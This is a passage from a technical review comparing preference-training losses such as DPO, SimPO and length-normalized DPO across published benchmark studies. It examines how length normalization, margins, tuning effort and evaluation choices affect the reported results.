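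DPO reduced the model's mathematical accuracy by a similar amount, though. On GSM8K with five worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3-Instruct scored 68.7% before preference training, 54.5% after DPO and 55.7% after SimPO, both trained with the better labels. Meng and colleagues give no results for DPO at lower learning rates, so it is unknown which method would do better on Llama 3 if both had to preserve the model's mathematical ability.

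The same version of the test, in the four original settings, gave these accuracies in percent:

| Starting model | Before | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3-Base | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 |

SimPO did clearly worse than DPO on Mistral-Instruct and Llama-3-Base and about equally well on the others. Losses in mathematics are therefore common to both methods, but SimPO is at greater risk in some settings. Adding a fine-tuning loss to SimPO in the run with better labels raised its GSM8K score from 55.7% to 64.1% but cut its length-controlled win rate to 41.4%.

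On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, SimPO lowered Llama-3-Instruct's score by only half a point when the prompt included five examples, but by 6.8 points when it included none. The model may have kept most of its knowledge but become worse at answering in the format the test requires. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, SimPO outscored DPO in four of the five Mistral and Llama settings, by as much as 7.5 points.

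Gemma 2 showed no such trade-off. At learning rates from $6 \times 10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$, its GSM8K score stayed between 87.4% and 88.3%, compared with 87.4% before training, and its MMLU score fell by at most 1.2 points. Meng and colleagues suspect an underlying difference between the Llama and Gemma models but do not identify it.

### Votes from human users

Meng and colleagues entered their SimPO-trained Gemma model in Chatbot Arena as an outside check. On September 16, 2024, it ranked 25th, while the original Gemma model ranked 36th. No other model with fewer than 10 billion parameters ranked as high. Human users evidently preferred the trained model to the original. The votes don't compare SimPO with DPO, because the team did not enter the DPO version, although they had also made it public.

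The votes also suggest that AlpacaEval overrated the model, which had a length-controlled win rate of 72.4% there against the GPT-4 Turbo baseline. Yet Arena users had ranked that version of GPT-4 Turbo 16th less than three weeks earlier, according to *Does style matter?* (2024) by LMSYS, which ran the site. The DPO version of Gemma also beat the baseline easily on AlpacaEval, so the overrating is probably not specific to SimPO. The reward model that labeled the training data may favor some of the same kinds of answers as the GPT-4 judge, and Arena users ask harder and more varied questions than AlpacaEval's simple instructions.

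Arena's voters like long answers too. LMSYS measured this with style control, which adds answer length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages to the Bradley-Terry regression that turns votes into ratings. For each feature, the regression uses the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum. The length difference is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. AlpacaEval's formula treats these two 20-token gaps alike and fits a separate length coefficient for each model, while style control uses one for all models.

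Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, eight times that of lists. Controlling for all four features moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. LMSYS caution that their analysis, like AlpacaEval's, is observational. If longer answers also tend to be better, controlling for length also removes some real differences in quality.

Arena publishes its text rankings both with and without style control, and a later copy of the table shows how the SimPO model fared. Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* reproduces the ratings of June 12, 2025, without the models' names. One row lists Princeton as the provider, which must be the Gemma model trained with SimPO. Two Google rows have a Gemma license and a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, and the lower-rated one is probably the original Gemma 2 9B:

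| Model, as inferred | Rating | Votes | Rank | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B with SimPO | 1,230 | 10,548 | 85 | 82 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1,206 | 57,197 | 103 | 98 |

A difference of 24 rating points means that the SimPO model would win about 53% of direct votes against the original. This advantage is modest next to the jump from 51.1% to 72.4% on AlpacaEval, but the confidence intervals do not overlap. Style control narrowed the gap in rank only from 18 places to 16, even though the SimPO model's answers on AlpacaEval were 17% longer than the original's. Length and formatting therefore do not explain most of the improvement that voters saw. The table lists no other Princeton model, so a DPO version remains untested under style control.

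## Length-normalized DPO in open model recipes

Developers of general-purpose models need a loss that works for mathematics, coding and factual knowledge as well as chat, so their choices provide different evidence from chat win rates. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) gives a complete recipe for turning Meta's Llama 3.1 into a chat model and compares DPO, SimPO and length-normalized DPO. Only length-normalized DPO improved on the starting model. Several later recipes use the same loss, mostly without testing it again.

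### Eleven runs on one dataset

For the comparison, Lambert and colleagues trained an early version of their fine-tuned model on UltraFeedback. They also tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

| Method | Learning rate | $\beta$ | $\gamma/\beta$ | Epochs | Batch size | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | | | | | | 55.7 |
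| SimPO | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 128 | 51.8 |
| SimPO | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 10 | 0.3 | 1 | 128 | 52.9 |
| DPO | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.1 | | 3 | 32 | 55.2 |
| PPO | $10^{-6}$ | 0.0325 | | 1 | 64 | 54.5 |
| PPO | $10^{-6}$ | 0.05 | | 1 | 64 | 55.5 |
| Length-normalized DPO | $10^{-7}$ | 5 | | 3 | 32 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalized DPO | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 10 | | 3 | 32 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 15 | | 3 | 32 | 55.7 |
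| Length-normalized DPO | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 2 | | 3 | 32 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalized DPO | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 5 | | 3 | 32 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalized DPO | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 5 | | 1 | 32 | 57.3 |

After further tuning, they settled on $\beta = 5$, one epoch and batches of 128 pairs, with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for the 8B model and $2 \times 10^{-7}$ for the 70B model. They say they normalize because it "intuitively aids with mitigating the length bias" in human and model preferences.

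The average appears to cover the twelve tests used to guide Tülu 3's development: MMLU, PopQA and TruthfulQA for knowledge, BigBenchHard and DROP for reasoning, GSM8K and MATH for mathematics, HumanEval and HumanEval+ for coding, IFEval and AlpacaEval 2 for following instructions, and a combined score from six safety tests. Only AlpacaEval 2 adjusts for length. The best normalized run beat plain DPO by 2.1 points. AlpacaEval 2 alone could produce that lead only if the two models' length-controlled win rates differed by about 25 points. In a related comparison on UltraFeedback prompts, models trained with DPO scored only 19 to 22% on AlpacaEval 2, so much of the lead probably came from tests that don't adjust for length.

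It is much less clear that dividing by length produced the lead. Lambert and colleagues tried six settings of length-normalized DPO but only one of plain DPO. Even if the two losses were equally good, the best two of the seven runs would both be length-normalized 71% of the time.

The number of epochs could also explain the result. At $\beta = 5$ and a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, training for one epoch instead of three raised the normalized score from 53.4 to 57.3. This 3.9-point gain is almost twice the lead over plain DPO, which was trained only for three epochs. The four normalized runs with the same learning rate and number of epochs as plain DPO scored between 46.8 and 55.7, against its 55.2. These runs also had weaker regularization, since plain DPO's $\beta = 0.1$ corresponds to a normalized $\beta$ of 25 for a 250-token answer.

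The SimPO trial was even smaller, with two settings and a quarter as many updates as the best normalized run. Its low scores here may not be typical. When Lambert and colleagues tested the Gemma 2 9B model that Meng and colleagues had trained with SimPO, it scored within a point of the original Gemma on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and a set of mathematics questions. Lambert and colleagues also computed the reference model's log-probabilities once and stored them, which reduced one practical advantage of SimPO because DPO no longer needed a second model in memory during training.

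The comparison gives one score per setting and no estimate of error. In other Tülu 3 experiments, changing the model that labeled the pairs moved the average by up to 0.7 points, and changing the learning rate of a 70B model moved it by up to 3.2. The normalized run that scored 56.1 is only 0.4 points above the starting model, so the evidence for an improvement comes mostly from the single run that scored 57.3. That result was a sensible reason to keep tuning the normalized loss, but it is weak evidence that plain DPO would have done worse with the same amount of tuning.

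All eleven runs used UltraFeedback, where chosen responses tend to be longer than rejected ones. Lambert and colleagues then used the normalization they had tested to train the final 8B model, whose preference data has almost no length bias. In that data, according to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, chosen responses average 444 tokens and rejected ones 441.

### Gains at 8B and 405B

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, preference training with the final recipe raised the 8B model's average on eleven non-safety tests from 57.2 to 63.0 but lowered its average on six safety tests from 93.2 to 87.3. AlpacaEval 2 accounts for 1.9 points of the gain in the first average, and the other ten tests improved by 4.3 points on average. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 31.2% to 42.6%.

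The results were different when Lambert and colleagues scaled the recipe to 405 billion parameters. Preference training raised the average over ten tests from 77.5 to 79.6. Almost all of this gain came from AlpacaEval 2, where the length-controlled win rate rose from 30.4% to 49.8%. The other nine tests improved by only about 0.3 points on average, and accuracy on MATH fell from 63.4% to 59.9%. The larger model had less room to improve on some tests (it already scored 93.6% on GSM8K), but the average alone does not show how narrow the gain was. Neither size has a matching run with plain DPO, so the scores cannot show how much normalization contributed.

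### Delta learning compares two averaged losses

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (July 2025) tests whether a model can learn from preference pairs in which both responses come from weaker models. In its main experiment, the fine-tuned Tülu 3 8B model was trained on pairs with chosen responses from Qwen 2.5 3B and rejected responses from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Its performance matched that of the same model trained on Tülu 3's own preference data, which relies on much stronger models.

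The study also trained the same model on the same pairs with SimPO. Its "DPO" is length-normalized throughout, because Lambert and colleagues had found that this generally worked better. The comparison is therefore between two averaged losses, one with a reference model and one with a constant margin:

| Test | Before | Length-normalized DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.1 | 69.4 | 67.8 |
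| PopQA | 29.6 | 31.7 | 31.1 |
| MATH | 31.2 | 42.6 | 40.6 |
| GSM8K | 76.0 | 83.4 | 81.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 12.2 | 36.1 | 28.4 |
| IFEval | 71.3 | 78.6 | 77.8 |
| BigBenchHard | 69.2 | 69.4 | 70.6 |
| DROP | 61.2 | 62.0 | 61.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 57.7 | 57.9 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 84.4 | 86.0 |
| HumanEval+ | 79.8 | 81.7 | 82.6 |
| Average | 57.2 | 63.4 | 62.4 |

SimPO lost to DPO by 7.7 points on AlpacaEval, the kind of benchmark it was known for doing well on. Without AlpacaEval, the difference between the two methods' averages shrinks from 1.0 points to 0.3. Part of the difference may come from selection. The researchers searched 32 combinations of settings for SimPO. For DPO they searched learning rates, $\beta$ and dataset sizes, then trained the best configuration with five random seeds and kept the best run. They don't mention doing this last step for SimPO.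 On this evidence, the two losses are about equally good outside chat.

The chosen responses in these pairs were shorter than the rejected ones, averaging 709 tokens against 777, possibly because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. The pairs therefore had no general bias toward long answers for length normalization to correct. Training still improved most scores, so the benefit of this recipe cannot depend on removing such a bias.

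Every DPO run was length-normalized, but training on GPT-4o's labels still produced answers about 200 characters longer than training on labels based on model size. Averaging log-probabilities over tokens therefore did not keep the labeler's preferences out of the policy.

The other result concerns bold section headings. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer when asked to include some. The researchers then trained it on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two. Afterward it averaged 81.1 per answer, and in one case it turned nearly every word into a heading. When both responses had three headings, the average after training was 6.1, and when the preference was reversed, it fell to 1.1. The researchers picked the settings by validation, which presumably favored more headings, so 81.1 may be close to a worst case.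 Even so, a loss that averages over tokens can exaggerate a small, consistent difference in the data many times over, much as plain DPO did with length in Park and colleagues' experiments.

### Five datasets under one loss

*When Data is the Algorithm* focused on preference data, so it adopted the normalized loss with fixed settings. It compared five preference datasets on fourteen tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, mathematics and coding, none of which relies on a judge to rate chat answers. The ten runs started from versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B fine-tuned on Tülu 3's examples, and all ten raised the overall average.

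With UltraFeedback, the average rose from 50.1 to 51.4 for Llama and from 56.6 to 58.4 for Qwen. This supports Tülu 3's finding that normalized DPO on UltraFeedback can improve a model's general ability, but it does not test the finding that plain DPO cannot. Depending on the dataset, Llama's average ranged from 50.2 with code data to 54.0 with Tülu 3's preference data. This 3.8-point range is larger than the 2.1-point difference between plain and normalized DPO in Tülu 3's comparison, although the two averages cover different tests.

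### A general loss with room for a margin

Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes models of 350 million to 8.3 billion parameters for phones and laptops. Its preference stage uses a family of losses that all divide by length. Let $\bar r_w$ and $\bar r_l$ be the length-normalized DPO rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. The general form is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\omega\, f\big(\bar r_w - \bar r_l - m\big) + \lambda\, g\big(\sigma(\bar r_w) - \sigma(\bar r_l)\big)\Big]$$

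The objective is length-normalized DPO when $\omega = 1$, $f = \log\sigma$, $m = 0$ and $\lambda = 0$. It is a normalized version of APO-zero, another direct alignment method, when $\omega = 0$, $\lambda = 1$ and $g(z) = z$. Liquid AI gives an example that combines the two, with $m = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$.

The second term is meant to keep the responses' probabilities from drifting. Suppose training has lowered both rewards, to −1 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. Without a margin, the DPO term pushes the chosen reward up and the rejected one down with the same strength, 0.12. The APO term, before multiplication by $\lambda$, pushes the chosen reward up with a strength of 0.20 and the rejected one down with only 0.05, so it mostly restores the chosen response's probability. This could help with a problem seen in SimPO, where a larger margin $\gamma$ lowered the probability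 of chosen responses.

Liquid AI likens its margin to SimPO's, but its example value of 0.1 is very small. At the listed $\beta$ of 5, this margin sets a target of 0.02 nats per token, a sixth of the smallest target that Meng and colleagues used. It raises a pair's initial weight only from 0.50 to 0.52. Liquid AI also combines the margin with a reference model, which brought no clear gain in tests by Zhao and colleagues.

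Liquid AI gives no specific reason for normalizing and reports no comparison with a summed loss. Its evaluation covers knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and multilingual tasks, but does not include a chat win rate. The 2.6B model scored 79.6% on IFEval and 82.4% on GSM8K after fine-tuning, preference training and a final stage that merged several models, so those scores cannot be credited to the preference loss.

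### Longer reasoning despite normalization

*Limite 1B* (2026) applies the loss to very long answers. The one-billion-parameter model solves mathematics problems with reasoning that often runs to tens of thousands of tokens. Its developers briefly trained it with length-normalized DPO before reinforcement learning, using 140 updates of 128 pairs and $\beta = 5$. The pairs came from the data for Olmo 3, an open model family, and followed the delta learning approach, with Qwen3-32B writing the chosen responses and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B writing the rejected ones.

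The developers credit the loss to Ahrabian and colleagues and did not train a version with the summed loss to check that averaging removes length bias. After DPO, answers were longer on all seven benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tokens before | Tokens after | Change in accuracy, 64k context | Change in accuracy, 128k context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 27,725 | 35,506 | +3.4 | +7.7 |
| AIME 2026 | 24,219 | 32,800 | +1.9 | +9.5 |
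| HMMT February 2025 | 35,037 | 42,709 | +5.7 | +9.4 |
| HMMT February 2026 | 37,825 | 44,842 | −2.3 | +7.7 |
| APEX Shortlist | 50,485 | 59,860 | −1.5 | +9.2 |
| BeyondAIME | 39,323 | 49,517 | −4.9 | +6.6 |
| ArXivMath May 2026 | 40,908 | 65,128 | −4.7 | +4.2 |

The lengths are averages at the larger context limit, and the changes in accuracy are in percentage points. Answers grew by 19 to 59%. The model solved more problems on all seven benchmarks at the larger limit, but it did worse on four of them at a limit of about 64,000 tokens, probably because more of its answers were cut off.

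Some of the added reasoning was probably useful, but much of it seems to have been unnecessary. The next stage, reinforcement learning with a cap on length, shortened answers by 35 to 48%, while accuracy at the larger limit fell by only 0.6 points on average. Reinforcement learning may also have improved the model's reasoning, so the extra tokens may have been useful when DPO added them. Still, answers grew during DPO, so averaging the loss did not keep their length stable.

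### Tested or inherited

| Source | Own test of normalization | Stated reason | $\beta$ | Main evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and colleagues | yes, on UltraFeedback | length bias in preferences | 5 | twelve tests, one length-controlled |
| *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* | no | Tülu 3's results | 5 or 10 | eleven tests, one length-controlled |
| *When Data is the Algorithm* | no | treats it as part of DPO | mostly 5 | fourteen tests, none length-controlled |
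| Liquid AI | none reported | none specific | 5 | knowledge, instructions, mathematics, languages |
| *Limite 1B* | none reported | summed gaps grow with length | 5 | seven mathematics benchmarks |

These results suggest that length normalization is suited to more than length-controlled benchmarks. Three of the five sources report no length-controlled score in their main evaluation, and in the other two that score is one of many. A loss that improved chat scores at the expense of mathematics or knowledge would have been a poor choice for any of these projects. The results show that normalized DPO is compatible with broad ability, but they don't show that it is better than plain DPO tuned with equal care.

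These five recipes are also not independent evidence for length normalization. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* cites Tülu 3 as its reason for using it, *When Data is the Algorithm* uses Tülu 3's training code, and Liquid AI cites both Tülu 3 and SimPO. The repeated $\beta$ of 5 also suggests that recipes inherited the value from earlier ones, because it corresponds to a plain DPO $\beta$ that is 40 times smaller for a 20,000-token answer than for a 500-token one.

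A direct test would take little compute, since preference training for the final 8B Tülu 3 model took ten hours on eight GPUs. Training plain DPO on the same pairs for one epoch, with several values of $\beta$ around 0.01, would show whether dividing by length accounted for the difference in results.

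## Many preference losses compared under one setup

Training many losses on the same data with the same code removes many of the differences that make separate papers hard to compare. Two 2026 studies that did this got different results for SimPO. One tuned every loss and found that SimPO performed about as well as DPO. The other used fixed settings and found that SimPO performed far worse on a small model and slightly better on a larger one. Both tested SimPO only as a whole, so neither directly measures the separate effects of length normalization and the margin.

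### Eight losses, each tuned

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight losses using the same two training stages. They fine-tuned a base model on UltraChat conversations, then trained it on UltraFeedback pairs. For most losses they tried at least six values of $\beta$ and three or four learning rates. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total.

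They divide the losses in two ways. One division is by score: most of the losses use the log-ratio of policy to reference model, while ORPO and a related loss, ASFT, use odds. The other is by how the loss combines the two scores. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between them, as in DPO. A pointwise loss judges each answer separately, as ASFT does:

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(-s(y_l)\big)$$

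If the chosen response scores 3 and the rejected one scores 1, this loss pushes the chosen response up with a strength of 0.05 and the rejected one down with a strength of 0.73. If they score 1 and −1, both strengths are 0.27. A pairwise loss treats the two cases alike because the gap is 2 in both.

Length normalization is not one of the divisions. Gorbatovski and colleagues averaged over tokens only where the original method did. These are the results on Llama models, as win rates in percent:

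| Loss | Type | Averaged | Reference model | 3B, length-controlled | 8B, length-controlled | 8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | no | yes | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 |
| IPO | pairwise | no | yes | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | pairwise | yes | no | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | yes | no | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | no | yes | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 |
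| NCA | pointwise | no | yes | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | no | yes | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | pointwise | yes | no | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 |

At 8B parameters, all four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise ones, by an average of 5.1 points of length-controlled win rate. At 3B, the average difference was only 0.5 points. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses use some of a model's capacity to adjust the overall level of the scores for each prompt, and that this matters most when the task is neither very easy nor very hard for the model.

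Averaging made much less difference. Among the pairwise losses at 8B, the two that average scored 0.5 points higher on the length-controlled measure than the two that sum, and 2.2 points higher on Arena-Hard. At 3B, they scored 0.7 points lower on the length-controlled measure. However, the losses that average are also the ones without a reference model, so harm from dropping the reference could offset a benefit from averaging.

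Comparing SimPO with IPO also counts against the idea that averaging mainly suits length-controlled benchmarks. On both Llama models and on Mistral 7B, SimPO's raw win rate was 0.3 to 1.5 points higher than IPO's, and its length-controlled win rate was 0.5 to 1.5 points lower. Each difference is small enough to be chance, but if SimPO benefited mainly from the benchmark's length adjustment, the pattern should have been the reverse.

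### ORPO as a test of the margin

Gorbatovski and colleagues removed ORPO's fine-tuning term, because their models had already been fine-tuned, and added a $\beta$. Starting from the same fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 13.4% with the term and 24.1% without it, compared with 23.4% for DPO. This supports the earlier suspicion that the fine-tuning loss held ORPO back in the tests by Meng and colleagues.

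Without that term, ORPO is close to SimPO with no margin, except that its effective $\beta$ varies from pair to pair. In the runs on Llama 3.1 8B, SimPO's target margin was 0.5 nats per token, yet the two losses scored within 0.6 points of each other on both the length-controlled measure and Arena-Hard. Once $\beta$ was tuned, the margin seems to have added little. The comparison is indirect because ORPO's odds also change the relative weights of the pairs.

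SimPO did slightly worse than the other pairwise losses in mathematics, where no judge is involved. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models on pairs of worked solutions and averaged their accuracy over six benchmarks:

| Model | DPO | IPO | ORPO | SimPO | Pointwise losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.2% | 30.0% | 29.7% | 28.9% | 28.4 to 29.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 32.8% | 32.3% | 32.8% | 31.5% | 30.8 to 31.0% |

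The last column covers the four pointwise losses in the earlier table. At 14B, SimPO scored lower than DPO, and about 70% of the gap came from one benchmark, Minerva. SimPO's best target was 0.8 nats per token for the 7B model and 0.05 for the 14B model, a sixteenfold difference on the same training data. The best $\beta$ for both models was 20, the highest value tried, so a higher one might have done better.

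### A smaller β for DPO on Mistral

Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B on the two datasets that Meng and colleagues had used for Mistral-Base. In the earlier results, SimPO scored 21.5% and DPO 15.1%. In the new runs, SimPO reached 23.1%, but DPO also scored above 22%, so most of SimPO's lead disappeared. SimPO still had the highest Arena-Hard win rate, at 22.3%, compared with 15.9% for IPO.

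The best $\beta$ for DPO was 0.005 on Mistral, half the lowest value Meng and colleagues tried, and 0.003 on Llama 3.1 8B. With the smaller $\beta$, plain DPO on Mistral did at least as well as their length-normalized DPO, which scored 21.0%. This is consistent with the suspicion that much of the apparent gain from normalization in that setting came from weaker regularization. The comparison is not exact because each team fine-tuned its own starting model, but the newer starting model was, if anything, weaker (6.9% against 8.4%).

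On Llama 3.1 8B, SimPO had seven settings, all with the same learning rate and target, while DPO had about 18. A larger search therefore does not explain SimPO's good results on that model.

### Twenty variants on school mathematics

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained models with many different losses without tuning any of them. The main experiment trained the 1.5B version of Qwen 2.5 with DPO and 19 alternatives, using five random seeds for each. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to GSM8K training problems, and the test was accuracy on GSM8K.

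DPO averaged 49.8%. ORPO scored highest, at 53.9%, and SimPO lowest, at 38.2%. After correction for the number of comparisons, only SimPO's score differed significantly from DPO's. Li concludes that changing the loss shifts scores by only about 1 point and recommends plain DPO over its variants. For models this small, however, Li prefers supervised fine-tuning to any preference method.

The data do not support Li's statement that the design could detect differences of 1 point. DPO's results had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds. If another loss varied as much, it would have to beat DPO by nearly 8 points for the corrected test to detect the difference 80% of the time. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points may well be real.

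The reported variation between seeds is doubtful. Li found that a bug in the training code gave every run the same data order, regardless of seed. For 12 of the 20 losses, the final training loss was identical across all five seeds, yet the published accuracies vary between seeds for every loss. Identical training followed by greedy decoding should give identical answers, so the source of this variation is unclear. After fixing the bug, Li retrained five methods with three seeds each. SimPO still scored lower than DPO (38.7% versus 49.1%), so its deficit does not depend on the bug.

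Averaging alone cannot explain that deficit, because ORPO also averages and came first. ORPO's fine-tuning term may explain its rank, since fine-tuning on correct solutions alone scored 54.4%. On this task, making correct solutions more likely seems to have helped more than separating them from wrong ones.

### A target of 5 nats per token

Li describes the settings as each method's published defaults, but the appendix lists $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ for SimPO, whereas Meng and colleagues used $\beta$ of at least 2. Li's values set a target margin of 5 nats per token, compared with 0.12 to 0.8 in the main settings of the original paper. To reach Li's target, a typical token of the chosen response would have to be about 148 times as probable as a typical token of the rejected response.

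Such a small $\beta$ also removes nearly all the weighting between pairs. If $d$ is the difference between the two average log-probabilities, the weight is $\sigma(0.5 - 0.1d)$:

| Difference $d$, nats per token | Weight in Li's runs | Weight with $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 1.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.08 |

SimPO therefore kept weighting pairs it had already learned almost as heavily as pairs it ranked wrongly. In tests by Gorbatovski and colleagues using Qwen 2.5 models on mathematics, the best $\beta$ for DPO was 0.1 at 7B and 0.05 at 14B, whereas the best for SimPO was 20. A shared value of 0.1 thus suited DPO but was 200 times too small for SimPO, at least on those larger models.

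Nearly constant weights are not always harmful, though. ORPO did best in the same mathematics tests with $\beta$ at 0.001 and 0.005, which leaves every weight close to one half. The learning rate may have added to the problem. Li used $10^{-6}$ for every loss, and at that rate SimPO had cut Llama 3's GSM8K score by about 20 points in the tests by Meng and colleagues. Li also trained for three epochs without tuning $\beta$ or $\gamma$, whereas *AlphaPO* (2025), which proposes a variant of SimPO, attributes SimPO's strong results to training for a single epoch and tuning both carefully.

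The number of training epochs can change a comparison considerably. Zhao and colleagues compared SimPO and DPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct after one epoch and after three, with further tuning for the longer runs. SimPO's lead shrank from 10.0 points to 4.8 in length-controlled win rate and from 3.8 to 0.6 in raw win rate, mostly because DPO kept improving. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, SimPO trailed DPO by 1.7 points in raw win rate after three epochs.

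### First place at 7B

With the same $\beta$ and $\gamma$, SimPO came first on the 7B model, at 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO. Li calls this a complete reversal of the ranking and attributes it to scale. The 1.9-point difference is about 1.4 times its standard error on GSM8K's 1,319 problems, and because of the fault in the code, each result comes from a single training run.

The ranking also depends on how the answers are graded. The figures above require the final answer to appear in a set format. Under a more flexible rule for finding the answer, DPO scored 85.0% and SimPO scored 81.0%, the lowest of the four preference methods. SimPO's first place under the strict rule is therefore due at least as much to formatting as to mathematics. Its lower score under the flexible rule may not mean worse reasoning, though, because that rule can pick up the wrong number if a model keeps writing after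 its answer.

Li trained the 7B models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, but updated all the weights of the smaller models in the main comparison. To check whether LoRA caused the reversal, Li used both methods on the 3B model and found little difference. Li could not run full training at 7B, so the check does not show what it would do at that size. The 3B results are also hard to interpret because the untrained model scored 62.9% under the flexible rule but only 10.7% under the strict one, so strict accuracy mostly measured formatting.

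The losses performed almost identically on other tests. At 1.5B, SimPO scored 26.7% on the MATH competition problems and DPO scored 26.5%. On three tests of general reasoning, SimPO averaged 59.0%, DPO 59.2%, and the untrained model 59.3%. Training consisted of only about 150 updates on GSM8K pairs, so the models may have changed too little for the choice of loss to matter on other tests.

These experiments provide little evidence about length bias. The pairs are solutions to short mathematics problems, and the test gives no credit for length, so a correction for a judge's or labeler's bias toward long answers would have little to correct.

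### Three changes in one comparison

SimPO changes DPO by averaging the log-probability over tokens, removing the reference model and adding a target margin. Each change can be made with or without the others, which gives eight possible losses, and a comparison of DPO with SimPO tests only two of them. The Mistral experiments by Meng and colleagues show that the effects are not additive, so the combined effect can't be found by measuring each change separately and summing the results.

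Those experiments cover six of the eight losses, enough to go from DPO to SimPO by two routes. One route adds averaging, then drops the reference model, then adds the margin. The other adds the margin first and averaging last. The changes in length-controlled win rate, in points, are:

| Change | Mistral-Base, averaging first | Mistral-Base, averaging last | Mistral-Instruct, averaging first | Mistral-Instruct, averaging last |
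|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | +5.9 | +9.6 | −5.1 | +13.0 |
| No reference model | −4.2 | −3.3 | +9.2 | −3.9 |
| Margin | +4.7 | +0.1 | +1.2 | −3.8 |
| Total | +6.4 | +6.4 | +5.3 | +5.3 |

On Mistral-Instruct, averaging appears to lower the score by 5 points or raise it by 13, depending on when it is added. Some of this difference must come from poor tuning of the intermediate losses, but some is expected because averaging matters far more once the reference model is removed. SimPO's overall lead is therefore almost no evidence of how averaging affects DPO.

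A new method can also make several changes at once. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* adds a penalty that keeps the combined probability of the two answers steady. Its version of DPO also divides by length to match the penalty. Comparing that version with plain DPO therefore measures the combined effect of both changes, and isolating the penalty's effect requires a comparison with length-normalized DPO. The SimPO version can be compared directly with plain SimPO, which already divides by length.

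### Studies that vary fewer things

In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) try to isolate such design choices. They describe a family of losses that fit the policy's reward gap to a target gap from a separate reward model. DPO is the case where the target gap is infinite. In their experiments, the same reward model labels the training pairs and scores the trained models, so the scores directly measure how well each loss optimizes the reward behind the labels. They tuned on one set of prompts and tested on others, which many chat comparisons do not do.

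| Llama 3 model | Loss | Win rate, chat prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | DPO | 70.5% | 71.6% |
| 8B | SimPO | 71.6% | 72.0% |
| 70B | DPO | 81.7% | 82.2% |
| 70B | SimPO | 79.6% | 77.0% |

The win rates are against the model before preference training. At 8B, with three runs per loss, the differences between losses are within the margin of error. At 70B, DPO led by 5.2 points on the AlpacaEval prompts, but each loss had only one run. Other choices mattered more than the loss. Running DPO for three rounds, with new answers from the latest model each time, raised the 8B win rate on the AlpacaEval prompts from 68.6% to 84.5%.

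The scores are not adjusted for length, so any bias the judge has toward long answers would raise their scores. SimPO still matched DPO at 8B, which suggests that its appeal at that size does not depend on length control.

However, the framework does not isolate length normalization. Sun and colleagues list SimPO without a margin as a special case in which the reference model's log-probability is proportional to answer length. Subtracting this term from a summed reward adds a fixed amount per token, whereas length normalization divides the reward by the number of tokens. If the reward is averaged first, a reference model that gives every token the same probability contributes the same constant to every answer, and this constant cancels, so SimPO without a margin is length-normalized DPO with a uniform reference.

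To test normalization itself, one has to keep the typical size of the reward unchanged. Khorasani and colleagues give a simple rule for this:

$$\beta_{\text{avg}} = \beta_{\text{sum}} \cdot \operatorname{median}\!\left(\frac{|y_w| + |y_l|}{2}\right)$$

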